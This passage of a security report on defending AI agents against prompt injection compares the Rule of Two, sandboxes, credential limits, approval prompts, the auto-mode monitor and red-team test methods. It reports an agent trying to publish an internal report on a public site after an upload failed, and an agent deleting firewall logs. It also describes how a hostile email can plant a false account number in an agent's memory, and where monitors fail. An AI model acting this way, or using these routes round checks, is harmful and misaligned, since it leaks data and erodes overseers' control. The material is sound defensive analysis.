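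Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers attacks that steal no data, which the trifecta misses. He soon objected to Meta's diagram for marking every pair of properties as "safe", since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could change only unimportant things. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is consistent, but it means the rule works only if the developer has correctly identified every system that matters.

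An agent can also satisfy the rule and still pay the attacker. Suppose the developer splits the purchasing assistant's work into two sessions. In the first, it reads the mailbox and takes notes but cannot pay anyone or send messages outside (A and B). In the second, it reads only its notes and prepares payments (B and C). The attacker's email leads it to note "Acme's account: 5521" in the first session, and it pays that account in the second. The rule prevents this only if the developer counts writing to memory as a change of state, or counts old notes as untrustworthy input. Meta's post treats a fresh context window as a new session and does not mention memory. Labels that stay with the notes and mark them as untrustworthy, as in FIDES, would prevent this attack.

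An assistant that only reads email and answers its user also satisfies the rule, but it can still pass on the false account number. Meta classifies misinformation in an agent's answer as a less serious outcome, but in an accounts department it could be the most expensive one.

### Protections outside the prompt

An agent acts through credentials such as keys and passwords, so anyone who hijacks it can use everything those credentials open. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), written by six agencies from five countries, describes an invented company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. Nobody reviews this access after the launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments.

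Credentials that cover only one task and expire soon afterwards would limit this damage. They would not stop the misuse of permissions the agent needs, such as the purchasing assistant's permission to prepare payments. Expiry also achieves little if the program checks permissions only at start-up, because the agent can keep using an approval that the company has since withdrawn. Losing permissions after each run also makes an agent less useful for recurring tasks. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every day.

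A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of permissions in its programming agent, describes sandboxes as safe but hard to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also does not protect the data inside it or make the agent's output safe. If a programmer copies the agent's code out of the sandbox and runs it, any malicious code in it runs with the programmer's access.

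Limits on outgoing traffic let the agent contact only approved destinations. They fail if an approved destination passes data on, as one of Microsoft's own services did in EchoLeak, or if it hosts both private and public material. The agent may look for such a route even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it.

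Meta suggests a stricter limit for a travel assistant, which would open only web addresses from a trusted source, never ones it had composed itself, so it couldn't write a secret into an address. An attacker who can see which known page the agent opens could still learn a little information, since a choice among 1,024 pages conveys ten bits.

The service that receives a request can check it again. For example, the company's payment system can refuse payments to any account that is not on the approved list, whichever program submits them. OpenAI advises companies that authorisation must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. The service's check fails if it verifies only the sender's identity, because a hijacked agent still has valid credentials. In the agencies' example, other agents had come to trust the procurement agent's output without question.

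Logs help a company find and repair damage, as long as the agent cannot change them. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and is asked to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. It deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Even intact logs may show only normal actions by a trusted agent, so they should also record whose request the agent was working on and what it had read.

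Some actions are easier to undo than others. Programmers can undo changes to a file through version control, which is one reason Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a further check. A payment may be impossible to recover, and nobody can take back a leaked password, although the company can replace it. Holding payments to new accounts for a day would give staff time to notice a mistake.

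### How carefully do people confirm?

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission requests in one count and 97% in a later one. Most requests are harmless, so these figures alone do not show carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the program replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

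Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like habit, although the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most confirmations with an automated check. But its usage data also suggest that many users don't review every command. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without confirmation, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with confirmations bypassed.

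The automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It uses a second model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This prevents text on a hostile web page, or a misled agent's justifications, from reaching the second model directly. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission.

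Sub-agents need special treatment because a task from the main agent looks to them like the user's own request. Auto mode therefore checks each task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's real request is still available for comparison. It checks the sub-agent's actions again at the end, but if they look suspicious, it only adds a warning to the report. This warning is also fixed wording, and the main agent may ignore it.

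Asking users to confirm actions probably works better when requests are rare and concern something the user can judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though users can reject a plan for being poor as well as for being dangerous. The purchasing assistant could ask only about new accounts and unusually large sums.

The confirmation feature also needs testing. OpenAI said the agent in its Atlas browser would pause on sensitive websites whenever the user switched away. When Willison tried this in October 2025 with GitHub and an online bank, the agent did not pause.

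### Three agents compared

The right protections depend on what the agent can do. The coding agent in the table has shell access, so it can run any command its account allows.

| | Email summariser | Purchasing assistant | Coding agent with shell access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | An employee acts on a false summary | A payment to an attacker, or a leak of company email | An attacker's code runs with the programmer's access, or reaches customers |
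| Suitable design | No tools or memory; plain text without links or images; the original email beside the summary | Approved accounts and spending limits enforced by the payment system; labels on emails, notes and sub-agents' reports | A disposable sandbox without production passwords; few outside connections; protected settings; review before release |
| Role of fixed wording | Main protection against crude injections and accidental instructions | Fewer mistakes and blocked actions, but no decision about payments | Project rules and reminders, but no control over access |
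| Remaining risk | False or missing facts | Overpayment within the limit, or a false account that staff add to the list | Hidden flaws that pass review, or leaks through permitted services |

The summariser can rely most on prompt wording, because the agent itself can only produce text. That changes when a developer adds a "reply" button or lets the program display images from the web.

For the purchasing assistant, a fixed plan, as in CaMeL, or the labels described earlier can limit what a hostile email changes. The list of approved accounts matters more than either, so the process for adding an account must not depend on the assistant.

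The coding agent is the hardest to restrict because its useful commands are also the dangerous ones. An agent that is allowed to run a programming language such as Python can do almost anything. The developer can limit what the agent can access, but somebody still has to judge the code it produces.

### A sound test

A developer should test the controls outside the model separately from the model's own resistance to injection. The controls can be tested without writing any injections, by replacing the model with a short script that requests the worst possible tool calls, such as a payment to 5521, a web address containing a password, or a change to the agent's own settings. If any of these calls goes through, the controls are inadequate, however well the model behaves. Testing the model's resistance requires the real model.

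1. Give the attackers the system prompt, the rules and a description of every defence. Let them see the results and revise their texts over hundreds of attempts, since fixed lists of attacks have made weak defences look strong.
2. Place hostile text in every channel the agent reads, including attachments, web pages, tool descriptions, skill files, memory and reports from sub-agents. For memory, plant the text in one session, clear the context, and run an unrelated task later.
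3. Record how far each attack got. A false account number in the notes is a failure even if no payment has followed yet.
4. Measure the damage as well as the attack success rate. If 5% of attacks succeed but none can cost more than $2,000, the expected loss per attack is at most $100. If 1% succeed and each costs $50,000, it is $500.
5. Run legitimate tasks with and without attacks, and report both utility and false blocks. A rate of 0.4% per action sounds negligible, but over 100 independent checks it gives a 33% chance of at least one false block.
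6. Repeat the test after any change to the model, the tools, the permissions or the prompt.

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how much these details matter. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on several programming agents. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable automatic review, followed the injected instructions in 5.83% of attempts. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand, which makes the result more credible.

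However, the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the systems being compared. They also used their own browser connection, so they did not test the protections in either company's browser extension. The 720 attempts were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, so they were not all independent. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence, but if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper limit is about 4%. OpenAI had also released a new version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the results, which could change OpenAI's figure.

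Developers need to test a fix on attacks that weren't used to develop it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode and kept another set secret. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's check, the check caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Testing only the attacks Anthropic had already seen could have exaggerated the improvement, and testing only earlier failures would have hidden the new misses.

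### Where official guidance disagrees

The main disagreement is over which tasks to give an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), state in joint guidance that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could drop a repetitive task altogether. Read strictly, this guidance rules out the purchasing assistant. The law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* describes the same guidance as recommending gradual deployment that starts with lower-risk tasks, which would allow riskier ones later.

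The Frontier Model Forum is more permissive. It treats the choice as a trade-off between usefulness and security, and accepts that some skilled users may apply agents to sensitive or high-stakes work. Its members sell such agents and so have an interest in that view, but a total ban would also exclude agents whose payments are tightly limited. The NCSC itself earlier advised giving a model no more power than the author of the text it reads should have. That advice is easier to apply to such cases than a general label of "low-risk".

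The Forum also summarises Meta's Rule of Two as a ban on combining all three elements of the lethal trifecta. This summary omits changes of state, which Meta had added. A developer who followed it could remove every outside connection from an agent and still let a hostile email alter the supplier list.

OWASP (2025) published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. The list, which Giskard (2025) reproduces, has separate entries for poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents, so it covers agent-written prompts better than the trifecta does. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's principle of "least agency" as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

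The guidance also disagrees about human approval. OWASP recommends human oversight but also lists the exploitation of people's trust in agents as a risk. Meta prefers ordinary software controls and human approval, while the Frontier Model Forum warns that confirmations people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". Anthropic has moved most routine approvals to a model but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Given the experiment with the testers, that advice is sensible only if such reviews are rare enough for people to read what they are approving.

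The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been more tentative. It asked for comments on agent security in January 2026, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the responses without setting requirements. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They also wanted the government to provide implementation guidance and promote standards. The Frontier Model Forum adds that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks, so developers who work through OWASP's list will often have to write their own tests.
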